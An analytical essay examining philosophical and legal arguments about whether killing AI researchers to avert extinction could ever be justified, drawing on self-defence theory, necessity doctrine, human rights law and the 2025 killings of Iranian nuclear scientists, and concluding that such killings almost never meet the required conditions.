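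Philosophers disagree about whether necessity is part of liability. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground*, "internalists" think it is. On their view, an attacker whom the victim could easily escape keeps his right not to have a grenade thrown at him. Awkwardly, a victim who throws it anyway then wrongs the attacker, who may apparently kill in self-defence. "Externalists" avoid this by making liability depend on the attacker's responsibility and treating necessity as a separate limit on what is permissible. Frowe takes an intermediate view, on which force must be a means of averting the threat but need not be the least harmful means. On her view, killing a researcher whose colleagues will finish the work just as soon would not be defensive.

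Liability alone does not make a killing right. Quong warns against confusing liability with overall permissibility. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, thinks that culpable attackers lose some of their rights even against unnecessary force, but denies that losing a right is what makes force permissible. A killing that wrecked a treaty could be wrong because it endangered everyone the treaty would have protected, even if it did not wrong the person killed.

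### How much responsibility is enough

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, defends the least demanding standard, under which you may kill someone who poses a lethal threat even if he is not at fault. She compares a villain who drives a truck at you, a driver who does the same because he has gone mad through no fault of his own, and a man who is falling on you from a height. She thinks you may kill any of them if you must, because each will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Many philosophers find this hard to believe about the falling man, who isn't doing anything and seems no more able to violate a right than a falling stone.

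McMahan instead requires that the person be responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not to blame for it. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver has done nothing wrong but chose an activity that everyone knows can kill, so McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be harmed. He thinks a person is not liable if someone has secretly wired their phone to a bomb, because nobody expects a phone call to kill people.

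Quong disagrees about the driver, because he thinks people become liable when they act in a way that would be permissible only if their victims had no right against the harm. Careful driving doesn't treat pedestrians as if they had no rights, since we allow it after weighing everyone's interests, including theirs. Quong still lets the pedestrian kill the driver, but for a separate reason, which is that people may give special weight to their own lives. An assassin who would die in an extinction along with everyone else has a weaker claim to this permission, because the killing would barely reduce the danger to him, whereas the pedestrian survives by stopping the car.

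In *Defensive Killing* (2014), Frowe asks whether a person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid posing a threat and intentionally failed to take it. This test would excuse people who could not have known that their work was dangerous, but it would give much less protection to someone who had read the warnings and could easily have found another job.

These accounts differ most over people who are barely responsible. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) includes among them people who act under duress and people who justifiably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will not cause wrongful harm. Bazargan's earlier paper, *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (2014), proposes that they are liable only to the harm they risk causing multiplied by their degree of responsibility. Somebody who is 10% responsible for a threat to one life would be liable to a harm a tenth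 as bad as death, and killing that person would need a lesser-evil justification for the other nine-tenths. McMahan also accepts that liability and lesser-evil justifications can be combined in this way. But the lesser-evil part has to meet the demanding standard for intentionally harming the innocent, so a defender of elimination could not escape the constraints on killing just by showing that a researcher bore some responsibility.

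### Stopping someone or making an example of them

An attacker might kill a researcher to end that researcher's work, or to frighten others into giving up theirs. *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (Warren Quinn, 1989) explains why this difference matters. An attacker who wants to end the victim's work would be just as well off if the victim had never existed, while one who wants to frighten others needs a victim and uses that person's death as a tool. Most of us think the second killing is harder to justify. For example, you may not pull a bystander in front of you to stop a bullet, even if you would otherwise die.

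The best argument for using a death in this way comes from Farrell's *Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990). An attack that goes unpunished can leave its victim more vulnerable to later attacks. Farrell thinks it can be fair to harm the first attacker to prevent those later attacks, because he caused the vulnerability, if the harm is roughly proportional to what the victim would otherwise suffer. This is a plausible defence of some punishment, but it justifies harming the wrongdoer only to prevent the extra danger he created. Thousands of AI researchers would be doing their work whether or not a particular colleague had entered the field, so killing that colleague to frighten them would punish one person for what others do.

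If killing a single researcher delays the field by only hours or days, as the estimates of replaceability suggested, anyone who hopes for a larger effect must be counting on fear among other researchers. But a justification based on fear does not limit the targets to scientists. Garren asks why a state that kills nuclear scientists to frighten their colleagues should not kill their spouses and children if that would work better. One could answer that the families have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed, but that reasoning also rules out killing any scientist who is not liable.

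### The case for killing weapons scientists

The strongest published case for killing scientists is about nuclear weapons. Tamar Meisels's *Assassination* (2014) discusses the killings of nuclear scientists in Iran. Meisels grants that scientists are legally civilians, that laws against murder protect them, and that there are powerful moral arguments against policies of assassination. But many just war theorists now treat civilians partly like combatants if they pose unjust threats or are responsible for them. Those theorists, and to some extent international law, already give munitions workers less than full protection. Because scientists who make weapons resemble munitions workers, Meisels concludes that they may sometimes be morally liable to direct attack.

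In *Debating Targeted Killing* (2020), Meisels and Waldron argue opposite sides. Meisels unreservedly defends killing terrorists during armed conflict. She is much more cautious about killing scientists, and offers a possible justification for rare cases, particularly those developing weapons of mass destruction for the governments of Iran and Syria.

The comparison with munitions workers is weaker than it first appears. Walzer thought that an army could attack these workers in the factory while they were working, but not in their homes. An assassin who waits for a scientist outside working hours would exceed that limit.

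McMahan's comparison with a sleeping soldier could give Meisels more support. Most people think it is permissible in war to kill a sleeping enemy soldier. When the soldier's side is fighting unjustly, McMahan explains this by the soldier's commitment to killing people who are not liable, for which he has trained and prepared. A scientist determined to build a bomb for an aggressive government has made a similar commitment. McMahan argues in *Individual Liability in War* that the same principles govern killing in war and in private defence. If so, the fact that the scientist is a civilian cannot settle whether he may be killed.

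But it is much harder to know what a scientist is committed to. Garren points out that designing a centrifuge does not prove an intention to build a bomb, let alone to use one. The scientist may also have had little choice. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, call threats against these scientists "morally indefensible" and write that Iran's own government has intimidated and imprisoned some of them. A scientist who stays in a weapons programme for fear of prison may be acting under duress and be barely responsible for the threat.

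*Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (Cécile Fabre, 2009) questions the traditional view that munitions workers may be attacked in war but workers who supply soldiers with food may not. Traditional theorists argue that soldiers need weapons in order to fight, whereas they need food simply as human beings. Fabre replies that an army cannot fight without food either. She argues that liability depends on how significantly someone contributes to wrongful killing, and that most civilian workers contribute too little to be liable to lethal attack. On this test, a bomb's chief designer might be liable even if hundreds of junior colleagues were not.

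Meisels's argument is also harder to apply to AI because AI engineers mostly want to build something useful, whereas designers of nuclear warheads know they are making something to threaten or kill people. If AI kills everyone, it will kill its engineers too. The engineers are more like the biologist in Garren's example, who studies a lethal disease that somebody could quickly turn into a weapon. Garren would allow a state to monitor the biologist and take other nonviolent precautions, but not to kill someone who has no malicious intent, however great the potential harm.

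### Rules in other people's hands

In *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?* (2011), Jeremy Waldron asks what would happen if the law allowed the killing of named civilians who have committed or are planning terrorist atrocities. Supporters of such a rule picture it being used against bin Laden, but his followers could use it too, and would say that the Americans were the terrorists. Waldron is nearly as worried about how governments on his own side would use it. Britain denounced Jomo Kenyatta and Archbishop Makarios as terrorists before they became the leaders of Kenya and Cyprus. South Africa's apartheid government said the same of the African National Congress, and in 1988 its agents tried to kill Albie Sachs, who lost an arm and an eye and later became a judge of the country's constitutional court.

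A rule permitting the killing of people who "knowingly build a technology that threatens humanity" would have the same defect. American and Chinese officials could each claim that the rule covered the other country's engineers, and some might sincerely believe it.

Every rule that permits force can be abused. Waldron replies that we tolerate this risk in self-defence because police investigate each case and courts settle the doubtful ones. Governments that kill people on secret lists do all they can to prevent such investigations. People acting in self-defence also have no time to consult anybody, whereas someone who plans a killing far in advance has time for a review. There is therefore less excuse for acting without a court the longer before the threatened harm the killing takes place.

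Waldron's defence of civilian immunity is unusual because it starts from a ban on all deliberate killing. He says that the laws of war permit killing combatants only because a total ban would be hopeless. Soldiers have shown that they can more or less keep to the distinction between combatants and civilians, even in terrible conditions. Waldron admits that the distinction looks untidy to a moral philosopher, and it has had many critics. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, says that McMahan and others have "radically undermined" Walzer's defence of it. But Waldron thinks it is reckless to replace a rule that people roughly follow with a better-reasoned one that they might not follow.

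This is a strong objection to a policy or a law, but it doesn't settle whether one particular killing could be right. Waldron acknowledges this, and McMahan also thinks the law should sometimes forbid what morality allows. But a person who acts on a private exception still relies on a principle that others can apply, and they may use it to justify killing different people.

Gross (2006), in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*, objects to naming the people to be killed. Soldiers may kill one another because they are enemies, without either side considering the individuals criminals. Naming a person as a target usually implies that he or she is guilty of something. In that case the person should be arrested and tried, and killing him or her without a trial is an extrajudicial execution. Gross allows one possible exception, for fighters who wear no uniform and whom an army cannot disable any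 other way. This exception would not cover AI researchers. They are not hiding among civilians in order to fight, so putting them on a list could only be a judgement that they are guilty.

### Killing before an attack

Building a dangerous AI system could take years, and the harm might come only at the end. If defensive killing always required an imminent threat, almost nobody involved would be liable until it was too late. Some philosophers think that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. For example, if a kidnapper tells a woman that he will murder her in a week, and her only chance to escape is to kill him today, it seems absurd to say that she must wait.

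McMahan's explanation also covers cases like this. A person who plans and prepares a murder raises the probability that an innocent person will die. If the only chance to prevent the murder comes early, either the planner or the intended victim must bear the risk, and it is fairer that the planner should. McMahan adds that killing the planner must be the best way to avert the threat, given its chance of success and its effects on innocent people.

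In his conference paper *The Morality of Targeted Killing* (2011), Fernando Tesón applies similar reasoning to states at peace. He imagines a king who is planning to invade his democratic neighbours against the advice of his ministers. A neighbour could wait for the invasion, strike first and start a war, or kill the king. Tesón suggests that killing the king could be permissible if it would save many lives, it had a just purpose, the king was morally culpable, and there was no workable non-lethal option. He considers only killings by liberal democratic governments, and ultimately thinks that even they should prohibit the practice by law.

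The king's death prevents the war because he alone wants it, but the head of an AI company is much easier to replace and usually doesn't want to kill anyone. Garren also rejects the argument that an assassination is acceptable because it does less damage than a war. That comparison supports the assassination only if the war itself would be justified. Similarly, capturing someone instead of killing them is no defence if you had no right to do either.

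Another chapter in the same volume, Finkelstein's *Targeted Killing as Preemptive Action* (2012), argues that the usual justification for killing in war does not cover many of the people on government targeting lists, because their connection to the fighting is too remote. Ordinary self-defence doesn't cover most of them either. Finkelstein therefore proposes a separate right of pre-emptive killing, which would extend the right to prevent serious violations to some that are not yet imminent. She insists that this right must be narrow, and it would not justify targeted killing as governments practised it.

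So the imminence requirement can probably be relaxed when someone knows that waiting would be fatal. The woman knows this because the kidnapper has told her his plan and locked her in. Nobody knows with similar confidence when the last chance to stop a superintelligence will come, and those who expect one soon have disagreed about the date by years. A project that takes years also gives governments many chances to inspect it, cut off its electricity or seize its chips.

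### Four people

Four imaginary people show how these conditions apply. For the sake of argument, assume that a superintelligence really would be likely to kill everyone.

| Person | Wrongful threat? | Responsible for it? | Killing necessary? | Threat imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge and does nothing with it | No | No | No | No |
| Student of AI | Hardly any | Hardly | No | No |
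| Laboratory engineer who sincerely believes the work reduces risk | Disputed | To some degree | No | Rarely |
| Knowing head of a project that the law forbids | Yes | Yes | Almost never | Only near completion |

A person with unused knowledge does not meet the first condition, even on Thomson's account, because knowing how to do something is not a threat to anyone, just as a chemistry teacher is not a threat merely for knowing how to make poison gas. A dictator might one day force that person to build a superintelligence, but then the dictator would be responsible for the threat.

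McMahan suggests that merely forming an intention could in principle create some liability, which might apply to a student who firmly intends to build a superintelligence. Killing the student would still be grossly disproportionate, because the student raises the risk so little. The student may fail the course, lose interest or be persuaded to work on something else, and even a determined graduate would be one of many thousands. There would also be years in which to try other measures. Garren treats the killing of students who plan to become nuclear scientists as an absurd result, and so as a reason to reject the reasoning that leads to it.

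The engineer is a harder case. If she is right that her work reduces the risk, she poses no wrongful threat, and killing her would make everyone less safe. If she is wrong but had good reasons for her belief, she is one of Bazargan's barely responsible people. McMahan's account could still make her liable, though Quong's probably would not. But under any of these accounts, milder options exist, including regulating her employer and persuading her with a good argument.

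The head of the forbidden project satisfies the first two conditions. He knows the danger and is breaking the law, and he could stop at any time. But killing him is unnecessary if the state can enforce its laws, because it can arrest him and shut down his data centre. The case is hardest when a government secretly runs the project in breach of a treaty, because nobody there will arrest him. Other states would still have to show that his death would stop the project, and his government could quickly promote his deputy to replace him. Disabling the computers would probably delay the project longer than killing him would.

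### Disagreement about the danger

Expert disagreement about extinction makes the engineer less blameworthy, especially if she has looked at the evidence and expects her work to help, but she may still bear some responsibility for a threat that may not exist. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Anyone who works on such systems has probably heard warnings of this kind. A driver who thought there was a 5% chance that the brakes would fail could not excuse a crash by saying that they would probably work.

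Disagreement is a much bigger problem for her attacker. She is liable only if the threat is real, and if it isn't, he has murdered an innocent woman. Frowe's earlier account of self-defence is more forgiving towards defenders who make reasonable mistakes. As Steinhoff explains in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, permissibility on this account depends on what defenders believe, while liability depends on the facts. Steinhoff objects, among other things, that Frowe makes this allowance mainly for urgent situations and that this contradicts other parts of her view. But even if Frowe is right, the allowance is for people who have seconds to decide, and an assassin who has spent months planning had time to learn that well-informed people disagree with him.

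### Small shares in a joint project

A large AI project may employ thousands of people, but the fact that each makes little difference does not make them innocent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, and each is clearly acting wrongly. Frowe likewise thinks, contrary to Fabre, that small contributions can make people liable.

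However, killing one of the torturers would hardly reduce the pain. Dividing the harm equally among the participants obscures this. Suppose a project with 2,000 staff raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which is 80 million expected deaths. Each employee's equal share would be 40,000 deaths, but killing one employee would not save 40,000 people. If the employer found a replacement and the project finished a day late, the killing would save only as many lives as a day's delay would, which may be none.

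Equal shares would also make far too many people liable. If 50 million subscribers provided half of the project's money and we assigned them half of the expected deaths, each would be answerable for 0.8 of a death, and killing one of them would seem almost proportionate. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Seth Lazar, 2010) raises a similar problem for McMahan. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, many civilians are legitimate targets in war, but if liability requires a lot of responsibility, many ordinary soldiers are not. A defender of elimination needs a standard that includes the engineers and excludes the subscribers, and nobody has offered one for AI.

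### What the case for harm would still need

The strongest version of the argument would apply only to people like the head of the forbidden project. It would need evidence of the danger that informed people could not reasonably reject, and proof that this person was knowingly creating it. It would also need proof that his death would end the project because nobody else could finish it, that he could not be arrested, and that his equipment could not be disabled. Some authority other than the killers would have to check all of this, and there would have to be too little time left for anything else.

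This is easiest to imagine in the last-minute raid raised in the *Sarah Connor* thread. If the people inside start shooting, the police may have to kill them but would have no reason to kill a scientist in the next room who steps away from the keyboard and surrenders.

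## What the law says about killing scientists

Criminal law treats an intentional killing as murder unless the killer has a defence that courts recognise. This applies both to a police officer who shoots somebody dead in a raid and to an assassin who waits outside a scientist's home. Governments must also follow human rights law and the rules on force between countries. The law of armed conflict, which governs fighting in war, is much more permissive than these other laws, and nearly every published argument that killing scientists is legal relies on it.

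### Murder and defence of others

Someone who plans to kill a scientist can commit a serious crime long before anyone is hurt. In California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, attempted murder requires intending to kill someone and taking a direct step towards it, even if that step is ineffective. Conspiracy requires two or more people to agree to commit the murder and at least one of them to act to further it. Solicitation requires only a serious request that somebody else commit the murder, even if that person refuses.

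Wanting to save humanity is not a defence to any of these charges. Defence of others can be, but the killer must have reasonably believed that somebody was in imminent danger of death or serious injury and that only immediate deadly force would prevent it. California's Supreme Court ruled in *In re Christian S.* (1994) that fear of future harm is not enough, no matter how great the fear or how likely the harm. Even people who expect extinction soon expect it in months or years, so the defence would fail for practically any killing of an AI researcher.

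The danger must also come from an unlawful attack. Training AI systems is legal, and a court would be very reluctant to call it an attack on anyone.

The closest precedents are killings of doctors who performed abortions, by men who believed they were preventing mass murder. Paul Hill shot and killed a doctor and the doctor's escort outside a Florida clinic in 1994. The trial judge did not let him argue that the killings were justified, and Florida executed him in 2003. Scott Roeder killed another doctor, George Tiller, in a Kansas church in 2009. The judge let Roeder explain his beliefs to the jury but did not let the jurors consider the lesser charge of voluntary manslaughter, because abortion was legal and Tiller was not about to perform one when Roeder shot him. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the murder conviction in 2014.

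California has a partial defence that reduces murder to voluntary manslaughter when the killer honestly but unreasonably believed that somebody was in imminent danger. It would not help someone who thought the danger was a year away. The state's Supreme Court ruled in *People v. Elmore* (2014) that defendants whose belief is purely a delusion cannot use it either and have to plead insanity instead.

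### Necessity

The defence of necessity, or choice of evils, looks more promising because it excuses some people who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The leading case on whether it covers killing is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). Two English sailors, a third man and a 17-year-old cabin boy had been adrift in an open boat for nearly three weeks when the two sailors decided to kill the boy, who was already very ill. The three survivors ate his body, and a ship rescued them four days later.

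The jury decided only the facts and left the question of guilt to the judges. Cohan (2006), in *Homicide by Necessity*, cites this as an example of how people avoid deciding which innocents should die. The judges ruled that the killing was murder. In a passage that Lyons quotes, Lord Coleridge wrote that a person may have "the plainest and highest duty" to sacrifice his own life. He also asked who should judge whether such a killing was necessary, and objected to leaving the decision to the people who would profit from it. The court imposed a death sentence, which the Crown reduced to six months in prison.

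English judges have since allowed at least one exception. In 2000, the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. Without the operation, both would have died within months, because the stronger twin's heart was keeping them both alive. But the surgeons asked a court first, and nobody doubted that the operation was the only way to save the stronger twin.

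The text most favourable to a defender of elimination is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. It justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. The harm need not be imminent. The Code's official commentary accepts that the defence can cover killing an innocent person to save a larger number. Because extinction is a greater harm than one death, it might seem that a sincere assassin need only convince a jury that he believed the killing was necessary.

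The assassin's defence would probably fail, even under the Code. The encyclopedia article *Justification* explains that section 3.02 does not apply if another provision deals with the specific situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence. The Code has a separate section on defence of others, which requires force to be immediately necessary against unlawful force. An assassin should not be able to avoid that requirement by calling his defence necessity. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302*, a Hawaii court applied this reasoning when it refused the choice-of-evils defence in a case that defence of others already covered. The commentary does help the assassin on one point, because it accepts that a person may act on a high probability of disaster, since nobody can guarantee that a raised knife will come down.

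Few American legislatures have adopted the Code's version. Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states never enacted a general necessity defence, and that the states which did restricted it heavily. He calls the Code's version "bad law almost everywhere". Courts can still recognise the defence without a statute, as California's do, but Cohan finds that the overwhelming majority of courts are very reluctant to apply it to intentional killing. Kentucky's statute excludes intentional homicide from the defence, and Missouri's excludes murder.

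Federal judges in the western United States can use the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Necessity (Legal Excuse)*. It requires a defendant to show that he reasonably acted to prevent imminent harm, that he reasonably expected his conduct to prevent it, and that he had no reasonable legal alternative. An assassin would therefore have to persuade jurors that it was reasonable to expect one death to prevent human extinction. This would be very hard even with jurors who were terrified of AI, given the evidence on how easily others replace a lost scientist.

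### Anti-AI protesters in court

At least one anti-AI protester has raised the necessity defence, in a case about a blockade. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) says that police offered to let them continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, and that they refused. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first of them to stand trial in the city.

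Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that the activist's lawyer would argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman, though a judge quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her, but the jury convicted her on all four charges. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026), the judge then dismissed one charge on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven.

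David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports the protester, said in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* that the jury had rejected her necessity defence. A jury gives no reasons and sets no precedent, and no appeal court appears to have ruled on the defence in an AI case. But she may have been lucky that the jury was allowed to consider it. In a 2016 trial of climate activists who had blocked an oil train, the judge allowed expert evidence on necessity and then told the jurors not to consider it, according to The Stranger's *Delta 5 Trial Update* (2016).

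California appeal judges rejected a similar argument in *People v. Weber* (1984), where protesters against nuclear weapons had blocked the entrances to a missile manufacturer and a submarine base. The judges said that hunger and homelessness are matters of survival too, as the fear of nuclear holocaust is, so a necessity defence that covered the protesters would also cover hungry people who loot markets. The defence requires an immediate danger and no legal alternative, and the protesters could have demonstrated lawfully. One of the trial judges had let the jury consider necessity, and the appeal judges said that even this was a mistake.

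In *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the California Court of Appeal reached a similar result about activists who entered poultry farms to rescue birds. They had hired a vet, consulted lawyers and timed the rescues to coincide with a conference. The court treated this preparation as evidence that they were not responding to an emergency. It also noted that they could have sworn a complaint before a magistrate, who would have had to order a search. An assassin who spent months choosing a target would face the same objection, and the balance between the harm done and the harm avoided would be much less favorable, since the activists had only trespassed.

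The activist in *Hsiung* did win on another point. The court held that he should have been allowed to tell the jury he honestly believed necessity made his conduct legal, since that belief could show he lacked the intent needed for conspiracy and one kind of trespass. Both sides have asked the state's Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken* (2026). Even if the ruling survives, it would be little help to someone on trial for murder, because a person can intend to kill while believing the killing is legal.

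### The right to life

A government could change its own criminal law to permit such killings, but it would still have obligations under human rights treaties. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. The United States is a party to the treaty, and China has signed but not ratified it. Governments may suspend some of the treaty's rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not this one.

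The Human Rights Committee, the expert group that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in its General Comment 36 (2018) that Article 6 lets officials intentionally kill someone only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Police could shoot a gunman under this standard, but officials could not kill researchers because their work might be dangerous in a few years. The comment is not binding in itself, though courts often take it seriously.

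*McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995) shows how demanding this standard can be, even when officials fear an immediate massacre. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three was armed or carried a detonator, and the car they had parked contained no bomb. By ten votes to nine, the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated their right to life. The court blamed the planning of the operation, because the authorities could have arrested the three at the border and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. It did not blame the soldiers, who had honestly believed what their superiors told them. The three were in fact IRA members planning a bombing, and the intelligence about them was far more specific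 than any forecast about superintelligence.

A ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court bears more closely on the argument that the stakes are high enough to justify killing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if someone meant to use it as a weapon. The court struck the law down in February 2006. It held that killing the passengers to save people on the ground, however many, would treat the passengers as mere objects and violate their dignity, even if they had only minutes to live.

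A defender of elimination could cite two parts of this judgment. The court held that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up. It also left open whether the state might demand more of innocent people when an attack aims to destroy the whole political community, since hijackings do not do that. Extinction would destroy that community, but both parts of the judgment concern deliberate attacks, and an AI engineer who thinks her work is safe is not attacking anyone.

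### Force against another country

Many of the people who could build advanced AI live abroad, so a government that wanted to kill them would also have to consider its legal obligations to the countries where they live. Sending agents to kill someone in another country without that country's consent violates its sovereignty. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter also forbids states to use force against one another. Lawyers are less sure that a single killing counts as "force" under the Charter, though Britain treated the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury as a use of force when it blamed Russia for it.

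Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also act just before an attack, and they usually cite the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that left "no choice of means" and no time to deliberate.

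Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 started a dispute over how far this right extends. Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor of international law, defends the attack in *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025). He argues that imminence depends on time, but also on how bad the attack would be, how likely it is, and whether the victim will have another chance to prevent it. He says a state facing nuclear attack may therefore act in its "last window of opportunity", because it may be unable to defend itself afterward. He points out that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had said in April 2025 that Iran was months, not years, from a weapon.

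Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, says pre-emptive strikes are always illegal unless the UN Security Council authorises them (quoted in Mekay 2025, *Airstrikes on Iran*). A group of UN human rights experts saw no evidence that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack. Even the Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* accepts that international law does not allow force against a weapons programme merely because someone might use the weapons later. Israel's Foreign Ministry maintains that the threat was imminent, and also that Israel needed no new justification because it was already at war with Iran.

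The wider view of imminence, if right, seems to fit superintelligence in one respect, because people who fear superintelligence also expect only one chance. But self-defence is a response to an attack, and a company that lost control of an AI system would be causing an accident, with its own government possibly among the first victims. Iran's leaders, by contrast, had called for Israel's destruction. The case for self-defence would be much stronger against a government that planned to use a superintelligence to conquer its rivals.

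For accidents, a state would more naturally rely on a different rule, also called necessity, which sometimes excuses a country for breaking its obligations. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked tanker outside its waters, to reduce an oil spill, and nobody seriously objected. The rule requires a "grave and imminent peril" and no other way to avert it. In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Some people think extinction from AI is such a peril, but they would have to prove it to judges, who could find eminent scientists who disagree. The rule never excuses aggression against another state, because the ban on aggression allows no exceptions.

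The United States also has its own ban on assassination. President Ford forbade political assassination in 1976, after a Senate committee exposed American plots to kill foreign leaders. President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 (1981) still forbids anyone who works for the US government from engaging in assassination or conspiring to do so. The order does not define the word. In a 1989 memorandum, the army lawyer Hays Parks concluded that it does not cover killing enemy combatants in war or killing in legitimate self-defence, and later administrations have taken much the same view. A president can also change the order without Congress's approval. The ban is therefore weaker than it sounds, but an American official who had a civilian researcher killed in peacetime would violate it.

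### When scientists lose protection in war

The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat, so a scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target even if he only does research. All other scientists are civilians, and deliberately attacking a civilian is a war crime. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, civilians lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Israel and Iran never ratified that addition, but lawyers generally treat the rule as binding on every country.

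The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to define direct participation in guidance it published in 2009. It had consulted experts for five years, but they could not agree on several points, so the guidance gives only the ICRC's own view. A civilian's act has to meet three conditions:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
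2. Direct causation: the act, or a specific military operation of which it is an essential part, causes that harm directly.
3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to help one side in the conflict by harming the other.

One of those experts, the American law professor Michael Schmitt, applied the conditions to nuclear scientists in *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025). He thinks the first is easy to satisfy, because merely possessing a nuclear weapon restricts what the opposing army can safely do, and the guidance requires only that harm be likely. The third condition excludes researchers whose findings happen to be useful for a bomb, but includes people who knowingly work on one. It also includes scientists whom the government forces to take part, because it concerns the purpose of the project, not the feelings of each participant. This is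 much harsher on people acting under duress than most of the moral theories discussed earlier.

The main difficulty is the second condition, which the ICRC interprets to mean that an act must cause the harm in a single step. It gives scientific research and weapons design as examples of acts that normally do not. The experts agreed that munitions factory workers keep their protection from direct attack, but disagreed about people who assemble roadside bombs. The ICRC saw assembly as too indirect. Experts with military experience objected that these bombs went off soon after they were assembled, in the same area, and were killing more coalition soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon.

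A footnote in the guidance records that the experts generally thought scientists should keep their protection, but that some wondered whether this could hold in extreme situations, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the outcome. The footnote has become very important to people who defend the killings in Iran, although it reports a doubt and does not state a rule.

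American lawyers have gone further. Parks thought that scientists who worked on radar or rockets in the Second World War were "far more combatants than civilians". In his 1989 memorandum, he suggested that a civilian is more likely to be a lawful target if the government would rather keep him in his job than put him in uniform. This is a poor test on its own, because Britain also exempted coal miners and many farm workers from military service in that war. Schmitt's narrower test is whether the person is indispensable to the use of force against the enemy.

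### The dispute over June 2025

The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026), which sets out Israel's official position, describes some of the dead as military scientists, who would be lawful targets because they belonged to the armed forces. It says that others worked for a research organisation in Iran's defence ministry and were developing and assembling nuclear weapons for use against Israel. All of these, it claims, had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were working towards a "pivotal effect" on the outcome of the conflict. This wording is very close to that of the ICRC's footnote, which the lawyers who drafted the document presumably had in mind.

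Schmitt, writing within days of the attack, was more cautious because he had not seen the intelligence and said he did not have enough facts. Based on public information, he leaned towards thinking the killings complied with the law of armed conflict, but he expected a fair number of lawyers he respects to disagree. The answer would depend on how advanced the weapons programme was, what each scientist was doing for it and how much that work mattered.

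Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann of Ruhr University Bochum disagree. In *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), they argue that scientists in nuclear research programmes remain civilians and that killing them deliberately is a war crime. They describe the American position as a minority view against an overwhelming consensus of academic experts. They say Israel could justify the deaths only as incidental harm from an attack on a legitimate target, such as an enrichment plant, and only if the harm was not excessive and Israel had taken all feasible precautions. That case would be hard to make for the scientists who died in their homes.

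Part of this disagreement is about facts. Dumont and Budelmann wrote that they could not confirm that any of the scientists killed in June 2025 belonged to the armed forces. If some did, as Israel says, their reasoning would make those men lawful targets. But the Foreign Ministry has not published its evidence, and it has an obvious interest in showing that the killings were lawful.

The Bochum writers have the stronger case on the general rule about civilians, because the ICRC's guidance clearly treats weapons research as indirect participation in hostilities. But they may overstate the consensus on nuclear weapons. Schmitt recalls a fair amount of support among those present for treating such weapons differently, though not everyone agreed. An exception for the few people assembling a bomb during a war would not be absurd, but it is much harder to defend one for the many others who might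 contribute to a bomb.

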